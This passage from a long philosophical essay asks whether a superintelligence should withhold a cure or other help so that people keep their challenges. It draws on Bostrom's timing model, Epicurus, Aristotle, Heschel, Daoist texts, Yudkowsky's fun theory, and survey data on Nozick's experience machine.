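Here *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, launching raises the average person's life expectancy whenever *x* is below about 97%.

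His later models allow for waiting while safety research lowers the risk, and many of them recommend a short pause. He does not consider waiting to preserve challenges, but the same formula can show how much those challenges would have to be worth to justify it. The cure case has no such risk, so *x* is zero, and launching is better unless *q*₀/*q*₁ is greater than *m*₀/*m*₁, which is 1,400/40, or 35. A year of life with its challenges would have to be worth more than 35 years without them. Because the model treats the risk of death as constant, this threshold is the same for a delay of any length.

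The answer depends heavily on how much life the help adds. Bostrom also considers a gain of only twenty years, which would leave the average person with 60 years to live. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and waiting breaks even for someone who thinks, as some people do, that life without real challenges would be a third worse. The figure of 35 is also too high for anyone who values the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, as Bostrom thinks most people do. But the calculation assumes that accepting help would remove all of life's challenges, which is very unlikely.

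Waiting also harms some people more than average. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have the most to gain from an early launch, and the old and sick are least able to wait for a later one. Giving extra weight to the worse off, as many theories of justice recommend, makes the best launch date earlier. People who enjoy hard problems tend to have the health and education to work on them, so they are seldom the people who would die during the delay.

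Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that the launch will kill everyone, which the cure case rules out. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it leaves out factors that affect the best timing. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion comes closer to the case for restraint, saying that ordinary people have wishes that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as wanting to live in a world they understand. That is a fair objection to the sum, but people can enjoy such a world only if they live to see it.

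### Choosing without knowing your place

So far each person has judged the cure from their own position. One way to correct for this is to ask what someone would choose without knowing which person they were. Rawls made this idea famous with his "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society.

The 2004 paper contains a more limited version of this device. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky says that people may advise the builders of a superintelligence, but that he will delete their names from the advice before he reads it. This rules out Dennis's claim, but it doesn't decide the cure case, because the researcher can still recommend that scientists keep their problems, and the patient can still recommend that sick people get cures.

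Choosing without knowing which person you will be is a more demanding test. Suppose you have an equal chance of being the patient, the researcher, the labourer or the contemplative. If the machine waits, you have a one in four chance of dying decades early, and if it provides the cure, you have the same chance of losing your part in a piece of research. The labourer and the contemplative lose very little either way. You would want the machine to wait only if you thought losing the research was about as bad as losing the decades, and most people, including most researchers, would not think so.

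More realistic numbers make the choice easier. Suppose that the disease causes 1% of the world's deaths and that 100,000 people are working on it. Over thirty years, 19.2 million patients die, or 192 for every researcher. If you were equally likely to be any of these people, waiting would be a good bet only if each researcher's loss from immediate help were more than 192 times as bad as a patient's death. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would choose immediate help whatever the ratio.

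A general policy of restraint is a harder case, because nearly everyone might then have a challenge to lose. If superintelligent help would prevent half of all deaths, going without it would mean just under four more deaths a year for every thousand people. Some mountaineers accept risks of that size for a single summit. People who did not know their place could not favour themselves, but they would still have to judge how much a challenge is worth. They might accept this risk if they expected to value challenge as mountaineers do, or refuse it if they expected to be more like everyone else.

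Vinding would object to settling the matter by a gamble. He thinks we should side with people whose suffering is so bad that they cannot consent to it and believe nothing could make up for it. He also expects people to be very cautious about such outcomes. He supposes, without survey evidence, that hardly anyone would accept more than a day of the worst suffering in return for ten years of the greatest happiness, a ratio of 3,650 to one. But the loser of a gamble still has to live through the result, and it may not comfort her that she would have accepted the odds.

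### What sufferers want for themselves

People who suffer often want more than relief. Disability activists have long used the slogan "Nothing about us without us". Many object when outsiders treat a disability as a misfortune to remove, while the disabled person is asking for a ramp, an interpreter or a job. Some Deaf people do not want to hear. A superintelligence that cured everybody overnight without asking would override the wishes of some of the people it meant to help.

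But giving people a say in the remedy is very different from holding it back. A patient who is offered the cure can refuse it, ask for a different treatment or join the search for a better one. If the machine withholds the cure, she can only join the search, and she has only five years for that. People who win a say may well ask for faster help. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists demanded both places on the committees that planned drug trials and quicker access to the drugs.

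An offer can still affect people who decline it. If most deaf people accepted a cure, the rest would have fewer people to sign with, and governments might become less willing to pay for interpreters. Deaf people could reasonably want to help decide how and when such a cure is introduced. That might justify some delay for their sake, but not for the sake of people who had hoped to discover the cure themselves.

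Outsiders may also misjudge how bad a condition is. Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives as good, although others expect them to be miserable. Researchers call this the disability paradox. Perhaps outsiders picture the lost ability and forget the rest of the person's life. Or perhaps some disabled people have adaptive preferences, meaning they have stopped wanting what they cannot get because their options are few. Bostrom's fable relies on this kind of adaptation. After centuries of living with the dragon, people had adjusted their expectations so far that many could no longer see how bad it was.

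Bostrom cites a study in which Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged eighty or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more. A year later, the patients who were still alive were even less willing to trade time for health.

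These patients seem to have valued their lives as they were more than others supposed, so the study is a good reason not to assume that sick people's lives are hardly worth living. It doesn't show that they would have refused better health in general, because the better health on offer meant giving up part of the time they had left. Nor does it support making people wait for a cure that would save their lives, since very ill people, if anything, cared more about staying alive than their representatives realised.

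Reflection might help people tell whether they are content with a condition or only resigned to it. Someone who is resigned may change her mind once a safe cure exists and she has had time to get used to the idea, while someone who likes her life as it is may still decline it. Both can decide with more confidence if the cure is available.

### How far urgency reaches

Someone can accept everything so far and still want a superintelligence to leave most problems alone. Popper's asymmetry allows this, because a mathematician with an unsolved problem is usually doing well anyway. Yudkowsky cites the story *With Folded Hands* as a warning. In it, robots protect people from all pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. He considers the future of humankind lost in that story.

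A superintelligence could treat the sick and leave mathematics to mathematicians, but in practice the two would be hard to separate. A theorem may speed up drug design, and better batteries may keep a clinic's refrigerator running. With many large problems, someone would suffer less if a machine solved them sooner. Anyone who defends restraint, or who wants the machine to act only in emergencies, needs some idea of how directly a problem must be connected to suffering to count as an emergency.

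The stricter the priority given to relieving suffering, the less often a superintelligence could leave challenges to people. Vinding emphasises that countless beings, including animals, are in unbearable pain at any time. If their relief always came first, a superintelligence might have to keep solving problems until no such pain remained, which could take a very long time. Mayerfeld's duty to relieve suffering is easier to combine with restraint, because other values can sometimes outweigh it. On either view the patient gets her cure, but it is less certain that the labourer would be spared long hours.

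## The case for rest as an ideal in its own right

An argument from urgent suffering gives little support to two of the four people in the cure case. The labourer's long hours wear him out but are hardly an emergency, and the contemplative has nothing wrong with her. Both could appeal to a much older idea, that the best human life is a calm one and that people tend to discover this by thinking about what they want. On this view, someone with few problems left is not missing anything, so nobody needs to leave problems unsolved for her sake.

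### How reflection could lead to calm

The Greek philosopher Epicurus wrote in *Letter to Menoeceus*, around 300 BC, that everything people do aims at freedom from pain and fear, and that someone who has this freedom doesn't need to look for anything else. He calls it pleasure, by which he means a healthy body and an untroubled mind, not drinking bouts or expensive fish.

Epicurus thinks people reach rest by reasoning about their desires. He asks them to separate natural desires from groundless ones, and then to identify which natural desires they must satisfy to be happy, comfortable or alive. An ancient commentator gave the desires for crowns and public statues as examples of groundless ones. Epicurus thinks natural things are easy to get and only worthless things are hard to get, so a person who has sorted her desires will find she needs rather little. A researcher who sorts his desires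 honestly might decide that his wish to be the one who finds a cure is groundless too.

Epicurus predicts that people who become wise through reflection will lose interest in most things that are hard to get. This is nearly the reverse of Rawls's prediction that people will enjoy activities more as the activities become more complex. Each prediction probably describes some people. Epicurus's is hard to test, for the same reason as Mill's. If somebody reflects for years and still wants glory, Epicurus can reply that she has not yet got rid of her false beliefs.

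Epicurean contentment differs from an adaptive preference like that of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Epicurus admits that luxuries are pleasant and says he can manage without them. He recommends being content with little when there isn't much, not always using little, and he thinks that people who need luxury least enjoy it most. If a superintelligence offered him a banquet, he could accept it cheerfully and not mind if he never had another.

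Epicurus's views on death are harder to accept. He holds that death is nothing to us, because good and evil require awareness and the dead have none. If he is right, the patient loses nothing by dying early, and the only harm in delaying the cure is the pain and fear of the people waiting for it. Even then, he gives her no reason to wait for the researcher's sake, since he counts bodily health as part of a happy life and the cure would restore hers.

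### Rest that is not recovery

It is not obvious what a person free of pain and fear would do all day. The Cyrenaics, a rival school, objected that Epicurus had described the condition of someone asleep. A generation before Epicurus, Aristotle had argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that happiness must be an activity, because otherwise a person could sleep through life and still be happy.

Aristotle thinks the best activity needs leisure, which he distinguishes from relaxation. We relax because we cannot work continuously, so relaxation is for the sake of further activity. But we are busy in order to have leisure, he writes, just as we make war in order to live in peace, and anyone who turned his friends into enemies in order to have battles to fight would seem murderous. On this view, it would be strange to regret the end of a disease because doctors no longer had it to fight, though defenders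 of restraint do not propose starting one for that purpose.

Aristotle concludes in the *Politics* that we need to work out what to do with our leisure (translated in Saint-Andre 2019, *Aristotle Research Report #10*). His answer in the *Ethics* is contemplation, which for him mostly means thinking about truths one already knows. He argues that it uses the best part of us on the best objects, that we can keep it up longer than any other activity, that it requires little from other people, and that we want nothing from it beyond itself. He adds that people who know something probably spend their time more pleasantly than those still trying to find it out.

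Many researchers would disagree with that last claim. The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing said that if God offered him either the truth or the endless search for it, he would choose the search, even if it meant always being wrong. But if Aristotle is right, a researcher gains when a machine gives him an answer he can understand. Nobody can contemplate a proof that no human has understood, so an Aristotelian could share the mathematicians' demand for human understanding without caring who found the proof.

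In *The Sabbath*, the rabbi and theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel (1951) also insists that rest is more than recovery. Philo of Alexandria had defended the Jewish day of rest by saying that it sends people back to work refreshed, as a pause does for athletes. Heschel thinks this defense is in the spirit of Aristotle, not of the Bible, and quotes Aristotle's remark that relaxation is for the sake of activity. But that remark is about amusement, and what Aristotle says about leisure in the next chapter is quite close to Heschel's own view that the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath.

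Heschel uses the Hebrew word *menuha* for this rest and calls it the essence of a good life. In Genesis, God makes heaven and earth in six days but finishes his work on the seventh, and the ancient rabbis concluded that he must have created something on that day too. They said it was *menuha*, meaning tranquillity, serenity, peace and repose, and that the universe was incomplete without it.

Heschel also thinks that a person entering the Sabbath has to accept that the world "will survive without the help of man". Yudkowsky complained that the Culture's Minds do not need its humans, but Heschel asks people to practise being unnecessary and finds joy in it. He asks this for only one day in seven. The blog essay *The Sabbath* (2013) is about his line that abstaining from work is an affirmation of labour, and someone who agrees with him may want real challenges from Sunday to Friday.

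### Doubts about the value of effort

The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper wrote *Leisure, the Basis of Culture*, a short book about Aristotle's idea, in 1947, when much of his country was in ruins (Pieper, 1998). He begins with the objection that people who are rebuilding their house have no time for leisure. He answers that they are also rebuilding a moral and intellectual heritage, and that leisure is one of its foundations. The Greeks had no positive word for everyday work and called it *ascholia*, "not-leisure".

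Pieper mainly argues against the belief that a thing is better for being difficult. He cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that virtue consists more in the good than in the difficult. People often admire loving one's enemies because it is hard. According to Aquinas, the difficulty shows how great the love is, but a love great enough to remove the difficulty would be greater still. Pieper suspects that someone who overvalues effort "refuses to let himself be given anything".

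Aquinas's point seriously challenges Bradford's account of achievement, because it suggests another reason why people admire effort. A hard climb shows how strong the climber is and how much she cares about reaching the top, so difficulty might be evidence of something good without being good itself. Bradford can reply that Aquinas was discussing love and virtue, and that climbing a mountain may be different. A climber who floated up without effort would seem to have achieved less, however much she loved the mountain.

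Pieper also thinks that people who cannot stop working may be avoiding themselves. He revives the medieval idea of *acedia*, usually translated as sloth, which he understands as a refusal to accept one's own existence. It can make people restless as well as lazy. Some researchers may be avoiding themselves in this way, but others keep working because they are interested in the problems they study. Secular readers will have trouble accepting his claim that leisure cannot survive without divine worship.

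In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a four-hour working day without relying on that premise. He imagines workers who make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day, until an invention doubles their output. In a sensible world, they would all go home after four hours. In the actual world, he says, they keep working eight hours and make too many pins, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. Total leisure is the same in both cases, but in the second it makes people miserable. The labourer might well fear something similar from a superintelligence. If it could do half his work, he would want a four-hour day rather than an even chance of losing his job.

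Russell also describes something quite like restraint. Soviet engineers planned to warm the coast of northern Siberia by damming the Kara Sea. He feared that such projects would postpone comfort for a generation while workers displayed the "nobility of toil" on the ice. He thought the rich had always preached the dignity of labour to keep the poor contented, and that workers found their happiness in their free time. His evidence was that he had never heard a working man say otherwise, but he had inherited an earldom the year before and may not have heard the full range of workers' views.

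But he wants this leisure for more than rest. He expects people with time and energy to paint, do science and take up active pleasures again, and he thinks a man who has always worked long hours will be bored if he suddenly stops. Much of his argument therefore supports letting people choose their own challenges, like the labourer who wants to build a boat.

### Restraint without a love of challenge

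None of this gives a powerful helper much reason to hold back. The *Daodejing*, a Chinese classic, does, without praising struggle. According to its translator, Eno (2010), several authors and editors compiled the book over perhaps a century, ending around the third century BC, and Laozi, the sage traditionally credited with it, never existed.

The central practical idea of the *Daodejing* is *wuwei*, often translated as "nonaction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not mean doing nothing, and it contrasts with action driven by selfish desire. *From Noncoercive Action to Shapelessness*, a scholarly article on the book's politics, translates it instead as "noncoercive action" and cites chapter 64, where the sage helps things follow their own course without forcing them.

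In Chapter 17's ranking of rulers, people barely notice the best one, and when the work is complete, they say, "We did it of ourselves." They love and praise the second-best ruler, fear the next and insult the worst. Chapter 29 warns that anyone who tries to control the world will ruin it. According to the encyclopedia, the book opposes even the benevolent intervention of the Confucians, because it treats symptoms and because deliberate attempts to improve people draw them away from a goodness they already have.

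The *Zhuangzi*, the other great early Daoist book, includes a story about this. Two emperors want to repay the kindness of a third, Hundun, who has no eyes, ears, nose or mouth. Everyone else has seven openings to see, hear, eat and breathe with, so they decide to give him the same, without asking whether he lacks anything. They bore one opening each day, and on the seventh day he dies.

A Daoist could therefore agree with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence should leave people alone, but for almost the opposite reason. Yudkowsky wants people to be able to struggle towards their goals, whereas the *Daodejing* recommends having fewer goals. In chapter 3, the ruler stops honouring the worthy so that people will not compete. Mathematicians who want to keep their open problems might not welcome this, since it would end honours such as the Fields Medal.

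It is also unclear how much the best ruler leaves to others. In another translation of chapter 17 of the *Dao De Jing*, the sages do the work themselves and people assume it happened on its own. That would be hidden help, which Yudkowsky rejects because he wants real control. A person who only wants calm may not mind hidden help, or care who keeps her roof from leaking.

The same ruler keeps people free of knowledge as well as desire, which fits badly with a procedure that asks what people would want if they knew more. Some scholars think the book's remarks about ignorance refer to the cunning that comes with ambition, while others suspect they are meant literally. On the literal reading, a superintelligence might have to keep people ignorant to keep them content, and people would probably object if they learned this.

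The book offers little support for withholding the cure. Chapter 27 describes a sage who is good at rescuing people and abandons nobody. Offering medicine to a woman who wants it is not coercion. A Daoist might worry more if the machine went on to improve her diet, her work and her marriage.

### Wanting calm and wanting help

How much challenge a person wants and how much help she wants are separate matters, and all four combinations are possible.

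| | Wants the machine to act | Wants the machine to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Wants calm | The labourer, if he would happily give it his job | The contemplative, if she fears that it will start managing her life |
| Wants challenge | A researcher who would like it to teach him and do his paperwork | A researcher who wants it to stay away from his problem |

Even if most people prefer calm to striving, that would not settle whether they want help at once or challenges left to them. The labourer wants a machine to remove his burdens soon. The contemplative may already have the life she wants, and a helper that keeps offering improvements could disturb it even if she refuses every one. Epicurus thought people would be calmer if they stopped expecting gods to reward and punish them, and a superintelligence that watched over everyone's choices might bring that anxiety back. Heschel, in a passage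 on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, praises the Sabbath as a day without money or the "idols of technical civilization". Someone who shares his view might want the machine silent on the Sabbath but accept its help the rest of the week.

Whether to release the cure at once is easier to decide. Heschel quotes the rabbinic rule that even the slightest possibility of saving a life overrides every prohibition of the Sabbath. That rule concerns religious law, not machines, but people who would break the Sabbath to save a stranger would hardly let one die to preserve someone's work. So the contemplative can want the cure released today and still ask the machine not to talk to her.

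### The effort that calm takes

These writers expect people who want to rest to work hard at it. Epicurus tells Menoeceus to practise his precepts day and night. Aristotle wants us to "strain every nerve" to live by the best part of ourselves. Heschel calls rest an art that needs discipline, and in chapter 41 of the *Daodejing* the best students practise diligently. Later Daoists linked nonaction to two exercises from the *Zhuangzi*, "sitting in forgetfulness" and "fasting of the mind". Pieper thinks relaxing is harder than making the utmost effort, because it is less under our control.

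Perhaps achieving calm is itself a challenge, and people who love rest have chosen an inner challenge over an outer one. Another well-known story in the *Zhuangzi* makes this view appealing. Cook Ding carves oxen so smoothly that his knife is still sharp after nineteen years. His work looks effortless, but he needed years to learn it and still slows down at a difficult joint. He could be an example of rest or of a mastered challenge.

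Pieper replies that effort may prepare people for insight without being what makes the insight valuable. We can test this by imagining that a superintelligence offers a pill for permanent tranquillity. Someone who values only the calm will take it. Epicurus has a reason to take it, though he might object that it leaves people's false beliefs in place. Heschel would surely refuse, because taking a pill does not sanctify a day, and for people like him the practice is part of what they want.

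Even so, this kind of challenge gives a superintelligence no reason to withhold help from anyone. A machine can finish the researcher's project, but it cannot be patient or attentive on the contemplative's behalf. She could keep practising in a world without disease, and probably more easily, since contemplation requires food and a healthy body, as Aristotle points out.

### Who praised rest

Critics say that defenders of restraint mistake the taste of a few thinkers for everyone's, and they could say much the same of defenders of rest. Aristotle doubted that slaves could share in happiness. Eno traces the *Daodejing* to a tradition of hermits and notes that it became popular with the ruling class, partly because it seemed to offer a route to power. Heschel admits that the rabbis often set a standard of observance beyond the reach of ordinary people. People with no wish to accomplish things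 are also unlikely to write books, so the written case for rest comes mostly from industrious people.

Some of these ideals reached further. Epicurus taught women as well as men at the Garden, his school in Athens. The Sabbath is a much stronger example. In Sefaria's text of Deuteronomy, the day of rest is also for servants, strangers, oxen and donkeys, because the Israelites had been slaves in Egypt. Heschel writes that Jews loved the day for more than two thousand years. This shows that large numbers of ordinary people can live with regular rest and treasure it. It does not prove that others would choose the same on reflection, since a commandment is not a free choice and people often come to love the customs they grow up with. Surveys that ask people how much they value calm and excitement give more direct evidence about the present.

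People within these cultures disagreed, so these books should not be read as statements of what whole cultures want. Eno's introduction retells a scene from the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, in which two hermits at their plough advise one of his disciples to give up on the world. Confucius answers that he has to live among people, and that he would not be trying to change the world if it were in good order. Daoists also disagreed among themselves. The encyclopedia describes one early commentary that treats the *Daodejing* partly as a guide to long life and another that denies it is about long life. In Greece, before Aristotle praised leisure, Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates, had taught that effort is good and held up Hercules as a model. Philo and Heschel both defended the Sabbath but disagreed about whether its purpose was to get people back to work.

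## Does the argument for restraint generalize from a few people's temperament?

Writers who praise challenge tend to love hard problems, and critics of restraint can use this to raise a projection objection. The objection is that people who argue for restraint enjoy difficulty much more than most people do, and that they learn about reflective wishes mainly by examining their own. If so, their arguments are little evidence of what a labourer or a patient would want after longer thought.

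Nobody seems to have published this objection in full. Parts of it appear in comments on Yudkowsky's essays, in a debate he had in 2008, and in a 2025 complaint by two AI researchers.

### Pieces of the objection

One reader of *Free to Optimize* wanted to be able to drop out of the game now and then and rest in an easier habitat, because people can despair. But that reader also expected to lose all motivation to work if the rules were easier than those of independent life. Readers of Yudkowsky's companion essay on computer games differed even more. One enjoyed occasional idleness and called another a puritan for thinking the hours would be better spent on real challenges. A third said that a game is not much fun until he has failed at it repeatedly. All of them had chosen to read long arguments on a demanding blog, so they were probably more alike in temperament than people in general.

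A broader version of the objection applies to the whole species. One commenter asked whether planning the future around fun might be like lizards planning it around basking on a hot rock. Richard, who had asked what Yudkowsky would do if people's extrapolated wishes turned out not to include fun, also thought that devoting a billion galaxies to fun would squander them. When Yudkowsky asked him to name something more important, Richard replied that what matters is the state reality ends up in, not anyone's experience of it. His view shows how far thoughtful people can differ, but hardly anyone shares it, so it is weak evidence of what most of them want.

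### One man's painful memories

Yudkowsky's description of himself is the best evidence that temperament plays a part. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of positions he drew up while debating the economist Robin Hanson, he calls himself "strongly individualistic". He writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf. When he tries to picture a good superintelligence, he imagines it setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background and finally vanishing when nobody needs it any more. He adds that this is only the thought of one human mind, and that it would be against his principles to program it into the machine.

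A few weeks later, in *Free to Optimize*, he described the desire not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent as an aspect of human morality. That is a much broader claim than one about himself, and he offers very little evidence for it.

Besides introspection, Yudkowsky appeals in the 2008 list to a known principle of psychology, that people are happier when they steer their own lives and do interesting work of their own. He cites no study there, and someone could be happier steering her own life and still want a machine to cure her. Mill and Rawls appealed to what people in general choose, though neither gathered data on those choices. It is therefore fair to call the evidence mainly introspective in Yudkowsky's case, but less fair in theirs.

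His taste may also be more common than the objection assumes. A reader of the games essay pointed out that ten million people were playing *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which some tasks take months. Another said in 2025 that self-help books already teach much of what Yudkowsky had written about challenge. But the first reader, who had played for over a thousand hours, said he played for the clear goals, visible progress and steady rewards. Unsolved problems in medicine rarely offer any of those. Surveys of what people in different countries value are better evidence than either remark.

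Some evidence links temperament to philosophical opinion. Yaden, in *The psychology of philosophy*, surveyed 314 professional philosophers and found that hard determinists, who believe that nobody has free will, tended to report more depression and less satisfaction with life. This correlation doesn't show whether the mood led to the opinion or the reverse, and it concerns views on free will, not challenge.

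Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Experimenters found intricate and unexpected patterns in the intuitions of Western adults, then looked for the same patterns in other cultures and in very young children. If intuitions are that stable, philosophers have more reason to trust introspection, because their own reaction to a case is a decent guide to how others will react. But people who agree about whether somebody in a story acted freely can still want very different lives.

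### What one person's wish tells you about others

One person's wish is some evidence about everybody else's. Suppose you had no idea how common a wish was, and the first person you picked at random had it. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds, that the next person has it too. But the rule assumes a random pick, and Yudkowsky chose to write about fun because he cared about it. People who prize an easy life are probably less likely to write essays on what a superintelligence should leave undone.

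People can also be bad at guessing the opinions of a group they know well. Bourget and Chalmers (2013) surveyed professional philosophers on 30 central questions and tested how well philosophers could predict the results. They found that philosophers have "quite inaccurate beliefs" about the distribution of views in their own profession, even though philosophers read each other's papers and argue at conferences. Philosophers will probably do worse at guessing what strangers would want after years of reflection that nobody has carried out.

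### Predictions, norms and very abstract loves

Yudkowsky's main answer to a charge of projection is that the builders of a superintelligence should not give it their own values. He says in the 2008 list that he has made this point over and over. If CEV found that the labourer and the patient would want something other than a helper that fades away, his picture would have been a wrong guess.

This answer works only if someone runs the procedure. Yudkowsky now advises against attempting CEV with a first AI, and anyone who designs a helper without CEV must rely on guesses like his. The projection objection then matters in practice, because nothing would correct the error.

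Hanson doubted that a procedure could remove its author's values from the result. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a man can love Suzy, or kind, pretty and funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, or even the one chosen by a judging process that an AI designed. But "even very meta loves are loves", so someone who wants a machine to love whatever a fair process chooses is still giving it his own love. Hanson allowed that this love may be superior, but said many people will regard the attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war against them.

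Yudkowsky replied that a person who volunteers to split a pie into three shares is not on the same moral level as one who seizes the whole pie, even though splitting it shows that he values fairness. He added that one might as well call George Washington just a tyrant who wanted democracy. Another commenter objected that Washington had personally crushed a farmers' rebellion against taxes.

Both men seem partly right. The pie-cutter is better than the thief, but he still has to decide what a fair share is. Thirds are easy to choose when all three people are equally hungry. If one is starving, as the patient more or less is, people who all value fairness may cut the pie differently. Choosing the improvements in CEV raises a similar problem, because different improvements might lead to a different answer about whether people would want challenges left to them.

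The argument came up again in August 2025, when two alignment researchers with conservative views complained on LessWrong that plans for AI come from a narrow and mostly liberal group. They counted Yudkowsky's fun theory among the liberal visions. Their complaint is perhaps the closest anyone has come to stating the projection objection, but they wanted more struggle in the future. They argued that limits, disappointments and real conflict give life meaning, and they compared an AI that removes all discomfort to a parent who always says yes.

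One commenter replied that they had mistaken a prediction for a norm. Yudkowsky predicts that many disagreements would disappear if people knew more and grew up farther together, but he designed CEV to work fairly well even where they don't. If longer thought would make people more conservative, CEV should produce a conservative result. Many LessWrong readers probably expect a more liberal one, but that is only a prediction. The commenter granted that Yudkowsky's proposal for better background rules leans towards individualism, and said this was worth noticing rather than taking for granted.

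One of the two researchers answered that people who rely on CEV assume its result will preserve what we value, as well as predict our opinions. If part of the value of settling a conflict comes from doing it yourself, a machine could destroy that value by working out the settlement for you, even if it predicted your view perfectly.

This reply identifies a real gap, but the projection objection doesn't fill it. A writer's unusual temperament is a reason to doubt the prediction that people would, on reflection, want challenges left to them. But the researcher's worry concerns the norm that a machine should do what people would want on reflection, which evidence about temperament cannot refute.

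Both sides also made confident claims about everyone without producing any data. A commenter thought it was basic human nature, for conservatives and liberals alike, to choose abundance when it is available. The researcher answered that humans want scarcity and conflict.

### How much the objection proves

If the projection objection succeeds, it takes away evidence for restraint but provides no evidence against restraint. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that most people would, on reflection, want challenges left to them, and a lover of hard problems tells you that they would. Because of his temperament, he is likely to say this whether or not it is true, say with probability 0.9 if true and 0.8 if false. By Bayes' rule, your estimate should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If his temperament entirely determined what he said, the two probabilities would be equal and your estimate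 would stay at 50%.

Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's temperament. Suppose a person who hates challenge would make the same prediction with probability 0.5 if it were true and only 0.1 if it were false. Hearing it from her should raise your estimate from 50% to 83%. By this standard, the most informative thing Yudkowsky says about restraint may be his exception for cancer. In the games essay, he imagines spending twenty years on a cure, learning new skills and making friends along the way, until an alien superintelligence offers one for thirty dollars. He says you should take it. He loves hard problems and has bitter memories of unwanted help, so his temperament can hardly explain that answer.

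The objection applies equally to writers who expect everyone to want relief. Someone who has suffered terribly, or thought about suffering every day for years, may overestimate how much other people would give up to prevent it. Vinding's account of reluctantly changing his mind is somewhat better evidence than most.

Projection is less of a danger in the cure case because we can ask the patient whether she wants the cure. But a writer is guessing when they claim that she would rather wait if she thought about it enough, or that the researcher, the labourer and the contemplative would all agree to put her first.

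### A comparison of philosophers with other people

Nobody has measured whether defenders of restraint want challenge more than the public does, but a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick offers a rough check on how far philosophers' wishes differ from other people's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces the version he published in 1989. A machine can give you any experience, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would connect for the rest of your life and forget that you had connected. Friendly aliens run the machine, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and many philosophers took the refusal as proof that people care about more than how their lives feel.

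Most philosophers would refuse to enter the experience machine. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, show that 76.9% of the 1,642 who answered this question would not enter or leaned that way, while 13.3% would enter and 9.8% gave some other answer. Excluding the last group, 85% refused.

Students gave almost the same answer. Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality when given Nozick's earlier version, in which people connect for two years at a time. Half of the classes were in philosophy and half in marketing, with no statistically significant difference between them. Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick's experience machine* (2018) used a shorter version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% of their participants refused the machine, but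 only 47% refused a pill that offered pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world. So when the question is close to Nozick's own, philosophers differ from other people only a little or not at all.

Changing the question makes a much bigger difference. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) reversed the choice. In its scenario, which McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes, you learn that a computer program has produced all your experiences so far. The operators apologize because they meant to connect somebody else. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay and they will erase your memory of the conversation.

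De Brigard put this to undergraduates who were new to philosophy. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to go back to their real lives when they knew nothing about them. Only 13% did so if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He concluded that people favour whatever life they are used to, real or not. He still thinks so, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that an aversion to risk may also put people off the machine.

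De Brigard's samples were small. The prison figure comes from 3 of 24 students, and Weijers points out that De Brigard never asked these students Nozick's own question for comparison. But a later study by Smith supports the general result. Smith asked a similar question of a more varied group in two countries, stressing that they would have to start their lives over in reality, and 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of the students in De Brigard's closest version.

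Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. When Weijers asked 77 students what would be best for Boris, 55% chose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris would enjoy life much more there, so people who value reality might still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. He made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online, and 73 (90%) chose reality.

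| Survey | Who answered | The choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers | 1,642 philosophers | Enter the machine or not | 77% (85% without "other") |
| Weijers | 79 first-year students | Enter the machine or not | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Members of the public | Enter the machine or not, shorter wording | 71% |
| De Brigard | Undergraduates | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 54% |
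| De Brigard | Undergraduates | Leave the machine for riches in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | 24 undergraduates | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| Weijers | 77 first-year students | A stranger's life, happier in the machine | 45% |
| Rowland | 81 people online | A stranger's life, equally happy either way | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland severely for not letting people answer that the two lives would be equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. His result is consistent with Weijers's if many people value reality but will give it up for enough pleasure. People may well treat challenge the same way, wanting some of it but giving it up for enough of something else.

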